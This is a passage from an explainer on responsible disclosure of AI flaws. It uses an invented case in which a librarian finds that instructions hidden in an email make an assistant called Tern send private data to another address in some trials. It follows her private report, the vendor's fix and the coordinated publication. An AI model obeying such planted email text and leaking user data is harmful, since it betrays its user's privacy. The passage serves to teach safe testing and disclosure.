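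The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, is also voluntary. In December Reuters reported that six companies, including Google and Meta, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors may find flaws that hobbyists can't reach, but they work for the company they audit. A hobbyist whose report goes unanswered would gain more from a required contact address and a date after which they can publish.

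### An invented report from discovery to publication

In this invented example, Leila, a school librarian, uses an AI assistant called Tern to sort her email. One morning, its summary of a newsletter includes an odd request unrelated to the newsletter. She suspects that text in the email has influenced the assistant.

Her mailbox contains messages about pupils, so she decides not to experiment there. She reads the terms of Tern's maker and finds a safe harbour that covers AI testing on a person's own accounts. She opens two new accounts and fills one with made-up messages.

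By the third day she has made 30 attempts, and in nine of them Tern has sent made-up private data to her other account. The true success rate is probably between 17% and 48%. She stops there instead of trying to make the attack more reliable, because the nine cases already show the harm and a stronger attack would be more dangerous if it leaked.

On day four she reports the flaw privately. She explains it in her own words, lists the version and settings, includes all 30 attempts and proposes to publish after 90 days. She suspects that another company's assistant, Plover, has the same flaw, but its terms forbid testing and offer no safe harbour. She does not test it and asks a coordination centre to pass on a warning.

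On day nine, a reviewer at Tern tries the attack three times, fails each time and closes the report. Leila points out that an attack with a 30% success rate has about a one-in-three chance of failing three times in a row. The reviewer runs 30 more trials, gets 11 successes and reopens the report. The company rates the flaw as high severity because of what is in people's mailboxes, even though the attack usually fails.

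The company's engineers then choose a fix. More training might lower the attack's success rate, but they decide that Tern should ask the user before sending anything to a new address. They also search their logs for signs that someone has used the flaw and find none. If they had found any, they would have had 24 hours to warn the European authorities.

Tern's maker offers Leila $400 on condition that she never publishes. She refuses the condition, and the company pays her anyway.

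The fix comes out on day 38. Some customers run an older version of Tern on their own computers, so the company publishes an advisory the same day and requests a CVE. The advisory names the affected versions and the setting to check, but leaves out the wording of the email. Leila could now publish her own account, but she waits because Plover's maker has confirmed to the centre that its product has the same flaw.

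On day 85, Plover's maker asks for more time. It has a fix in testing and a release date, so Leila and the centre agree to one 14-day extension. The maker releases the fix on day 101. Leila publishes her account three days later. She leaves out the attack text but includes the results of all 30 attempts, including the 21 that failed.
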